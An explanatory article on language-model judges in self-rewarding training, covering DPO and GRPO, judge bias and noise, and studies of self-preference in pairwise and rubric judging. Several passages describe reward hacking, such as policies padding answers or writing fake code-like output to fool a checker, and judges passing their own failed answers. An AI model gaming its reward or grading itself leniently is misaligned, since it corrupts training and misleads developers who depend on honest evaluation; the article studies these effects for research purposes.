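# Self-preference and exploitability of language-model judges in self-rewarding training

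## How a language model's verdict becomes its own training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and then learns which of its possible answers people prefer. People originally supplied most of the training signal for this later stage by choosing between two answers, but developers now also get it from language models. A language model that scores or compares answers is called a judge, and the model in training, whose answers it judges, is called the policy. In self-rewarding training, the reward comes from the policy itself, either from its verdicts on its own answers or from statistics of those answers, such as how often they agree.

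Training on AI feedback goes back to 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model judge answers by a set of written principles, a method they named Constitutional AI. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credit that work with pioneering the use of such principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues published work on learning from AI feedback, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists among the applications of judges that choose between two answers.

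One reason to use a language model as a judge is cost. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) treated human rating as the gold standard for preferences but found it "exceptionally slow and costly". The other reason is that many tasks have no answer key. A program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests, but it cannot grade a travel blog post. Zheng and colleagues tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on such open-ended questions, and it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. A self-judge, meaning the policy itself or a frozen copy of it, is more convenient still because the developer needs no second model.

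### Three formats for a verdict

In a pairwise choice, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In a direct score, it reads a single answer and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. With a rubric, it reads an answer beside a list of criteria and marks each as met or not met. Shan and Shao write the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

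where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $c_k$ the $k$-th criterion, $s$ the judge's mark on it and $w_k$ its weight. A medical rubric might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and one point for plain wording.

When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, and the order in which the judge reads a pair can change the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers in 2023, GPT-4 made the same choice in only 65% of cases. They then asked for a verdict in both orders and counted a win only when the two matched. Direct scores avoid the problem of order, but they can miss small differences, shift when the judge model changes, and often produce ties. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on text descriptions whose true ranking the experimenters knew, and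 both were more accurate when they compared than when they scored. The stronger judge's scores clustered at the ends of the scale, with 274 descriptions at 0 and 731 at 9, so about half of the pairs that mattered were tied.

A developer can also show the judge a correct solution. A judge without one is called reference-free and sees only the question and the answer. On ten mathematics questions, each presented in both orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. The test was very small and the model is old, but the finding matters for self-rewarding training, where there is usually no reference solution.

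### From a choice to a preference pair

The simplest way to train on verdicts is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The developer samples two answers to a prompt from a starting model. Someone picks the better one, and the prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ go into a dataset. Training then minimises

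$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability under the frozen starting model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. Each fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. The loss decreases when this factor rises for the preferred answer and falls for the rejected one.

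Rafailov and colleagues also derived the weight each pair gets in a training update. The weight is close to 1 while the policy, relative to its starting point, still favours the rejected answer, and it shrinks towards 0 once the policy orders the pair as the label does. Verdicts that contradict the policy's current preference therefore produce the strongest updates, whether or not those verdicts are correct. The original design used human labels, but a language-model judge can supply them instead without any other change to the method. If the judge scores answers, for example against a rubric, the developer can sample several answers and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest.

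### From a score to a group advantage

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works on the numbers themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method, has the policy write a group of answers to one question, 64 of them in its own experiments. A reward model scores each answer; a judge can do the same job. GRPO then centres and scales the scores within the group:

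$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{d}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $m$ is the group's mean score, $d$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. If a judge scores four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If all four answers had scored 7, every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

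If a judge gives every answer two points too many, centring removes the error, because the mean also rises by two points. Scaling, however, can amplify small biases. The last answer gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the scores are 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 or 2, 2, 2 and 10. When the answers to a question are about equally good, a slight bias in the judge therefore affects the advantages as much as a large difference in quality would.

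GRPO introduces biases that don't come from the judge. Its loss averages over the tokens of each answer, so it penalizes each token of a bad 800-token answer half as much as each token of an equally bad 400-token answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this length averaging and the scaling step among the method's systematic distortions, and describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both but has noisier updates. If answers grow longer during a GRPO run, that therefore doesn't prove the judge prefers longer answers.

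GRPO can also use pairwise verdicts. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for tasks without a checkable answer, in which the judge compares the policy's answer with a high-quality reference answer, with instructions to avoid position and length bias.

### How close the judge is to the policy

In the closest arrangement, the judge and the policy share the same live weights, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. An update that strengthens a mistaken belief can therefore raise the reward for it. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measured this coupling in arithmetic training where the reward came from the policy's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. When a single policy supplied the reward, the reward increasingly credited wrong answers and stayed strongly coupled to the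 policy's confidence.

If the judge is a frozen copy of the policy, changes to the policy no longer affect the judge. But the copy keeps every blind spot the policy had when it was copied, and training can still move the policy towards answers that the copy misjudges. It is unclear whether a frozen judge is safer than a live one, which changes with the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports a comparison in which the policy exploited a frozen scorer near step 100, while a live one held up for 150 steps. However, that scorer measured the model's certainty and wrote no verdicts, and live versions collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

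A judge can also be more distantly related to the policy, as another model from the same family (one developer's line of models, which usually share data and training methods). In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as the policy and its larger Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The two have different weights, but they may well favor similar responses.

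An unrelated judge comes from a different developer than the policy, the model being trained. In a baseline run in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored the answers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with which it shared no weights, and the score served directly as the reward. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, the policy's win rate rose from 30.0% to 42.2%. But the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, fell from 28.2% to 26.9%. Using an unrelated judge may remove self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above what its quality warrants, but it does not remove biases that most judges share.

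### True quality, bias and noise

Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{judge score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}.$$

Bias is the part of the error in a judge's score that depends on features of the answer other than its quality, such as its length or confident tone. The rest is noise, which varies randomly, so the same answer might get a 6 on one reading and a 7 on the next.

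The difference between noise and bias matters because training adds up many verdicts. Suppose noise moves each score by about one point in either direction. Over 10,000 padded answers, the errors nearly cancel, leaving an average error of typically around 0.01 points. A bias of 0.1 points in favour of padding does not shrink, so it ends up ten times larger than the remaining noise, even though it would be undetectable in any single answer. The policy then pads more often, more of its answers receive the bonus, and padding is reinforced again. Centring removes any bias that applies equally to every answer to a prompt. So when all the answers in a group come from the policy, a flat bonus for the policy's own text cancels, and self-preference can steer training only through a bonus for the answers most typical of the policy.

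Gupta and Joshi use one number to express the effect of random errors by a judge that only accepts or rejects answers. If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer earns a reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The difference, 0.6, is the fraction of a perfect judge's signal that remains. The signal is weaker but still favors right answers.

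*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic checker errors. The study trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, with four answers per question, and added errors to an exact checker. With an error-free checker, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 85.6% correct on the first attempt. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model reached 82.2%. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code-like text with an invented result.

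Noise cancels over many prompts, but it can swamp the comparison within a single group of four. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that the error left after centring is the answer's own noise minus the group's average noise. If those errors are independent and Gaussian, with the same standard deviation as true quality, an answer one standard deviation above its group's mean gets an advantage of the right sign only about 88% of the time. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) reports that standard GRPO collapsed at 20% noise. In Gupta and Joshi's review, a Llama model collapsed at 30%, while a Qwen model lost less than four points at 40%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that comparison within a group dampens noise in individual rewards, yet they gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics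 by estimating the error rates and correcting for them. The amount of noise a run can tolerate depends on the model and the training budget.

### A small bonus for length

An invented example shows how small the judge's bias can be. Suppose a policy's answers have true quality scores spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and one answer in ten is padded with sentences that add nothing. The judge scores quality perfectly but gives padded answers an extra 1.5 points. It therefore prefers the worse answer only when a padded answer is exactly one point worse than a plain one. Among pairs where one answer is better, this happens in fewer than one in fifty at the start, and in one in twenty even when half of all answers are padded.

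Suppose the policy now writes four answers to every prompt, the judge picks the best, and training continues until the policy pads as often as the winning answers did. The padded share rises from 10% to 15% in the first round, because padded answers beat equally good unpadded ones and some that are slightly better. In later rounds it reaches 23%, 33%, 46%, 59%, 72% and 82%. If the policy learns only this habit, the average true quality stays at 5.5 while the average judge score climbs from 5.65 to 6.74. A judge that gives out the same 1.5 points by tossing a coin for each answer makes more mistakes in the first round, one in twenty, but the padded share stays at 10% on average.

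The example makes the bias easier to exploit in one respect, because padded answers are available for selection from the start. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly accepted answers within a certain range of lengths proved hard to exploit. In most settings the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and training was only slower. The checker did more damage when the range was wide, or when it was near 300 tokens, a length the model's answers were already moving toward.

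The padded policy is an example of reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term while average true quality stays level or falls. By that definition, a run in which answers become both better and longer is not reward hacking, even if much of the rise in score comes from length, so the boundary is less sharp in practice than on paper. The judge's scores can't reveal reward hacking because they rise in either case. Detecting it requires a held-out check, which is a measure of true quality, such as exact match or unit tests, that neither judge nor policy sees in training. Where answers are either right or wrong, the check yields the judge-truth gap, the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

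## Whether judges favour their own text: the summary experiments and their re-test

Self-preference matters for self-rewarding training because the judge reads almost only its own text. The best-known evidence of self-preference comes from experiments on news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own summaries, and whether they do so because they can tell which ones they wrote.

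### The summary experiments

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 then summarised the same articles. Each model also acted as a judge, reading an article with two summaries, one its own and one by a human or another model, with no hint of who wrote which. One prompt asked which summary was better, and a separate prompt asked which one the model had written. In both tests the score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. "Recognition" here means only a good score on the second test, and the researchers do not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

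GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from the others. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50%, though Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from human ones. When the prompt showed a single summary and asked whether the model had written it, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had.

All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. That alone proves little, since the models' summaries may have been better. The study had no human quality ratings to check this, so it relied on an indirect argument. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a probability of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and both judges respond only to quality, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries 0.3. In the experiment, the two probabilities added up to more than 1 for each pair of models,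 which suggests that each model favoured its own summaries on some articles.

The argument assumes that both judges can detect the difference in quality. If GPT-3.5 couldn't, it would give each summary about 0.5, and the sum would be 1.2 without any self-preference. This is plausible, because GPT-3.5 reversed its choice in 58% of pairs when the experimenters swapped the order of the two summaries, compared with 89% for Llama 2 and 25% for GPT-4.

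### Training models to recognise themselves

To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well the models recognised their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labelled with the correct author, and tested them on the other 500. Both models then recognised their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. Across the differently trained versions, the preference score rose linearly with the recognition score, and training on one dataset had the same effect on the other.

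The study also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks: choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fell on the same line. The experimenters checked that training on recognition had not made the models better writers. Some of the trained models could no longer summarise, and judges preferred the summaries of the rest to the original model's with an average probability of 0.46.

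One objection is that the two prompts are almost identical. Both show an article and two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes to which summary it prefers. This would also explain the control models, since a model trained to pick the longer summary may pick it under both prompts, and its two scores would then move together without any recognition. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments provide evidence for the causal claim but don't fully validate it. They also point out that a model could recognise its own text by length, in which case length would not be a rival explanation.

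In another test, without fine-tuning, they labelled each summary with its author, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2 as the judge. An author label can therefore sway some judges, but a model judging its own outputs in training is usually not given one.

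### Familiar text

A model might also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text that is probable under their own weights, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a text consists mostly of words the model would be likely to choose. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model.

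The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It measured a judge's bias as how often it picked its own answer when the human voter preferred that answer, minus how often it picked the other answer when the voter preferred that one. GPT-4 agreed with voters in 94% of the cases where they preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42% of the cases where they preferred the other model's (118 of 278). Its bias score was 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the others had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

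The 0.52 probably overstates the bias. Voters preferred GPT-4 in almost nine cases out of ten, so some of the 278 votes against it may have been careless or a matter of taste. When GPT-4 preferred its own answer in those cases, the measure counted this as bias even if the answer was better.

To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and compared how often judges and voters chose the first answer. Four of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For these four, the preference was about the same whether the pair included the judge's own answer or came from two other models, so authorship seemed to make no difference at equal perplexity. But the experimenters could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the explanation is untested for the model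 with the largest bias. Newer Llama models showed the same preference for low perplexity, but the dataset had no answers by those models, so the experimenters could not compare how they judged their own text and other text.

In GRPO training, a judge's bias towards familiar text would do more harm than a bias towards text it recognises as its own. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which cancels a flat bonus for all the policy's own text but not a bonus for its most typical answers.

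### When a better model rightly prefers itself

If GPT-4 writes better answers than GPT-3.5, it should prefer its own, and a high rate of self-preference then reflects good judgement. One way to distinguish good judgement from bias is to use tasks with a correct answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rival models on MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and MBPP+ (short programs). The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

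Models that solved more problems also picked the right answer more often as judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. They favoured their own answers more often too, and those answers were usually correct. On MATH500, when exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

When its own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models tended to do this more often than weaker ones on both tasks. Chen, Wei and colleagues contrast these figures with the model's overall rates of choosing its own answer, 55% and 52%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the overall rates include questions where both answers were right and a tie was a sensible verdict. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the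 harmful self-choices, and models trained for long reasoning made the fewest.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses what it calls gold judgments, the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its bias score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgments give them. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judgments gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' judgments alone would have suggested that Qwen favoured its own text.

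The gold judges are also language models and may share biases with the judges they check. On 100 instructions, their verdict matched that of human annotators in 74% of cases. Measured against the gold judges, larger judges were less biased. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had a bias of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter one had 2.1. This seems to contradict the finding on checkable tasks, where stronger judges stuck more to their wrong answers.

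### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a formula that helps to explain the contradiction. They start from the same idea of bias, the average probability a judge gives its own answers minus the share of cases in which those answers really are better, and split it into two parts:

$$\text{Bias}=(1-\text{Acc})\times\text{ILSP}-\text{Acc}\times(1-\text{LSP}).$$

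Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the average when it is better. The first term measures how much the judge favours its own worse answers, and the second measures how much it undervalues its own better ones.

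Suppose a judge's answers are better on 60% of questions, and it gives them a probability of 0.8 when they are better and 0.5 when they are worse. Unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the bias is the difference, 0.08. If the judge gave its worse answers 0.3 instead, unearned credit would fall to 0.12 and the bias to zero. The judge would still favour its own worse answer in many cases, so Roytburg and colleagues look at ILSP alone, which is close to the harmful choices that Chen, Wei and colleagues counted.

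Suppose a judge can't tell good answers from bad ones and gives every answer 0.5, and its own answers are better on only 10% of questions. Its unearned credit is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, its unrecognised merit is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and its measured bias is 0.40. This judge has no self-preference, and the 0.40 comes from its weak writing and weak judging. The smallest Qwen model's 41.7 points look very much like such a case. In a comparison with the same rival, Roytburg and colleagues found that this model gave its own inferior answers a probability of 49.8%, almost exactly chance.

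### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

ILSP alone does not solve the problem, because a judge that guesses will also choose its own wrong answer half the time. The re-test therefore added a control. When the judge's answer to a question is worse than a rival's, the control replaces it with a third model's answer that also loses to the rival's. The judge then compares two answers that are not its own. The difference between the probability it gave its own losing answer and the probability it gives the substitute is the surplus that may come from self-preference. If several substitutes are available, the control averages over them. A statistical test then checks whether a judge's average surplus on a dataset is above zero.

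On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a surplus of 20.0 points. The 86% above counts final verdicts, not probabilities. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6%, 5.1 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues and of both Chen groups, and to a fourth study. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, the surplus was significantly above zero. In 21 it was zero or negative. The surplus generally grew with the size of the judge, as the results for the Qwen2.5 models show (in percentage points, with a dash where there was no test):

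| Parameters | AlpacaEval | MMLU | MATH500 | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.2 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | −0.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 billion | −2.3 | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| 7 billion | 4.9 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| 14 billion | 9.2 | 12.9 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| 32 billion | 11.9 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 72 billion | – | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 |

The increase is steady on AlpacaEval and MMLU but uneven on the other two. The largest models make few mistakes, so their figures come from small samples, with only 20 questions for the 72-billion-parameter model on MATH500. Llama models follow the pattern on MMLU, where the surplus rises from −12.6 points for the 3-billion model to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B, but on MATH500 the surplus is negative for all four Llama judges. On AlpacaEval the control reverses the order that Chen, Wang and colleagues found. The smallest judge has no surplus, and the 14-billion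 one, which had seemed nearly unbiased, has a surplus of 9.2 points.

The study's abstract describes its headline figure, 89.6%, as the share of all self-preference that the statistically significant results cover, but the body describes it as the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for. Only the second description fits the results table. For each judge on each dataset, the table gives the percentage by which subtracting the probability for the substitutes reduces the probability for the judge's own losing answers. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the fall from 54.1 to 20.0 is a reduction of 63%. The unweighted average of these percentages is 89.6% over the 50 judge-dataset combinations outside the summary datasets, and would be 93.5% with the four summary combinations included.

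The 89.6% figure is an average reduction in the surplus, not the share of judges, verdicts or questions that are free of self-preference. Each combination counts equally, whether it has 20 questions or more than 2,000. Where the surplus is negative, the reduction exceeds 100%, so judges that were harsher on themselves than on others offset judges with a real surplus. Capping these reductions at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The remaining tenth is also an average, which hides the difference between small judges with no surplus and large ones with a surplus of 20 points.

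The summary experiments held up worst in the re-test. GPT-4's surplus was −17.8 points on CNN/DailyMail and −22.8 on XSUM, and GPT-3.5's figures were about as low. Both judges thus gave other models' inferior summaries a higher probability than their own inferior ones. But the re-test has weaknesses too. GPT-5 labelled the better summaries, after a small check against human judgements. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Both the judge's summary and the substitute had lost to the same rival, but the substitute may have lost by much less, in which case a good judge would favour it. The re-test also used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, so it doesn't address the linear relationship between recognition and preference.

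The control has held up in some checks. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family barely changed the overall results. The experimenters also tried using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those from the two models closest to it in accuracy. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus was about 8 points under either restriction, against 13 with all substitutes. The surpluses of some smaller judges changed sign, so small surpluses in the table deserve little trust.

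Step-by-step reasoning was a less reliable remedy than Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported. With reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's surplus on MMLU fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but Qwen2.5-14B's surplus on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. These comparisons are rough because the versions with and without reasoning used different numbers of questions.

A small surplus is only partly reassuring for self-rewarding training. If Qwen2.5-72B gives its own wrong answers a probability of 54%, the 34 points it would also give another model's wrong answer still produce bad rewards. Using a different model as the judge wouldn't necessarily help, because a judge that struggles with a question struggles with everyone's answers to it. The control also doesn't show how much of the rate comes from familiar text. If another model's wrong answer is as probable under the judge's weights as its own, the subtraction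 removes that bias along with the uncertainty. Every experiment here also compared the judge's text with text from another source, whereas in self-rewarding training both answers usually come from the policy.

### Hiding the author

If recognition drives self-preference, disguising a judge's text should weaken that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each answer included a choice and a short justification, so the experimenters could check whether the judge had picked the correct answer. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, judges that identified an answer as their own were much more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.63).

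A separate model disguised the judge's answer by replacing two words with synonyms. Recognition fell, and judges chose their own wrong answers less often. Mistral-Small, for example, picked the right answer in 33.5% of these cases instead of 26.8%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in 31.4% instead of 28.3%, so most of the errors remained. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers in 500 pairs, and judges reacted less to the same changes when the answers weren't theirs. But swapping words also makes an answer less probable under the weights of the model that wrote it, so the result is consistent with both familiarity and recognition.

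Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in its own style. They expected the effect to shrink again, but recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. With the style equal, the remaining difference was the choice of answer, and judges preferred the one they had chosen themselves. A self-judge shares the policy's mistaken answers as well as its style, and paraphrasing changes only the style.

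Style still influenced the larger models. When the experimenters swapped the justifications, so that the judge's own was attached to the rival's correct choice and the rival's to the judge's wrong one, the three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, while the two smaller ones became less likely to.

Style also mattered on open-ended tasks. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the bias score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This score counts weak judging as bias, so part of the drop may have another cause.

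The long-passage experiment was the fourth that Roytburg and colleagues re-tested, this time with three judges. Llama-4-Scout kept a surplus of 6.5 points, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had deficits of 6.5 and 7.6 points. They did not re-test DeepSeek-V3, whose judgments had given it a 73% win rate when the true rate was 66%.

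## Judges marking code and medical advice against checklists

Most experiments on self-preference have a judge choose between two answers. Marking a single answer against a rubric leaves less room for taste and gives the judge no second answer to compare. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favour their own text under these conditions. Most did when they marked code, but the effect ranged from none to a factor of twenty.

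### Twelve models mark each other's answers

The study used twelve models from five families: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two Llama 4 models from Meta, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered the same prompts and then marked all twelve models' answers.

Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The study turned the 5,685 hidden unit tests for 177 of them into criteria, so the judge had to decide whether code would pass each test. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, many about things like tone. No program can check those, so the study used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the correct verdict.

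The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer fails. For judge $J$ and author $G$, let $O(J,G)$ be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of $G$'s failed criteria that $J$ marks as met. The self-preference ratio is

$$R(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G\in S_J}O(J,G)},$$

where $S_J$ is the set of authors from other families. A lenient judge has a high rate for everyone, so its ratio stays near 1. A ratio of 2 means that the judge passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

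GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these as passed, a rate of 0.380. This is about 20 times its average rate for the ten unrelated authors, 0.0188, which gives each author equal weight. Pooling the ten authors' failures gives a lower rate of 0.0142 (252 of 17,722) and a ratio of about 27. The pooled rate gives more weight to weak authors, who fail the most tests, so GPT-5 evidently caught their failures more easily than those of strong authors.

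### What the ratio hides

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its 128 mistakes about its own failures barely affect that figure, because it marked almost 70,000 criteria. The table shows the results for code and, in the last column, the ratio on medical advice.

| Judge | Accuracy on code | Own failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Ratio, code | Ratio, medical |
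|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 0.80 |
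| Qwen3-30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku passed the same share of their own failures, about half the share that Llama 4 Scout passed of its own. GPT-5's ratio is so high because it caught nearly all the failures of unrelated models. Scout passed 68% of unrelated failures, so its ratio could not exceed 1.47 even if it passed every failure of its own. The difference between the two pass rates is less extreme, at 36 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for Llama 4 Maverick, between 11 and 17 for five other judges and under 5 for the rest. Qwen3-235B's ratio is below 1, but its uncertainty range includes 1, and the model rejected so much correct code that only 65% of its verdicts were right.

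On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, though most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong marks among 32 failures. Gemma 3 4B marked 141 of its own 143 failures as passes, but 89% of its marks were correct because models follow most of these simple instructions. When the study had Claude Sonnet do extra reasoning, at low, medium or high effort, instead of using its default setting, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

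On HealthBench, both Llama judges graded their own answers more strictly than those of other models. Maverick wrongly passed 17% of the criteria its own answers failed, compared with 24% for answers from unrelated models. Llama's answers failed more criteria than any other model's, so their failures may have been easier to spot, but the ratios between these error rates hardly changed when the researchers compared the Llama models only with models whose answers were of similar quality.

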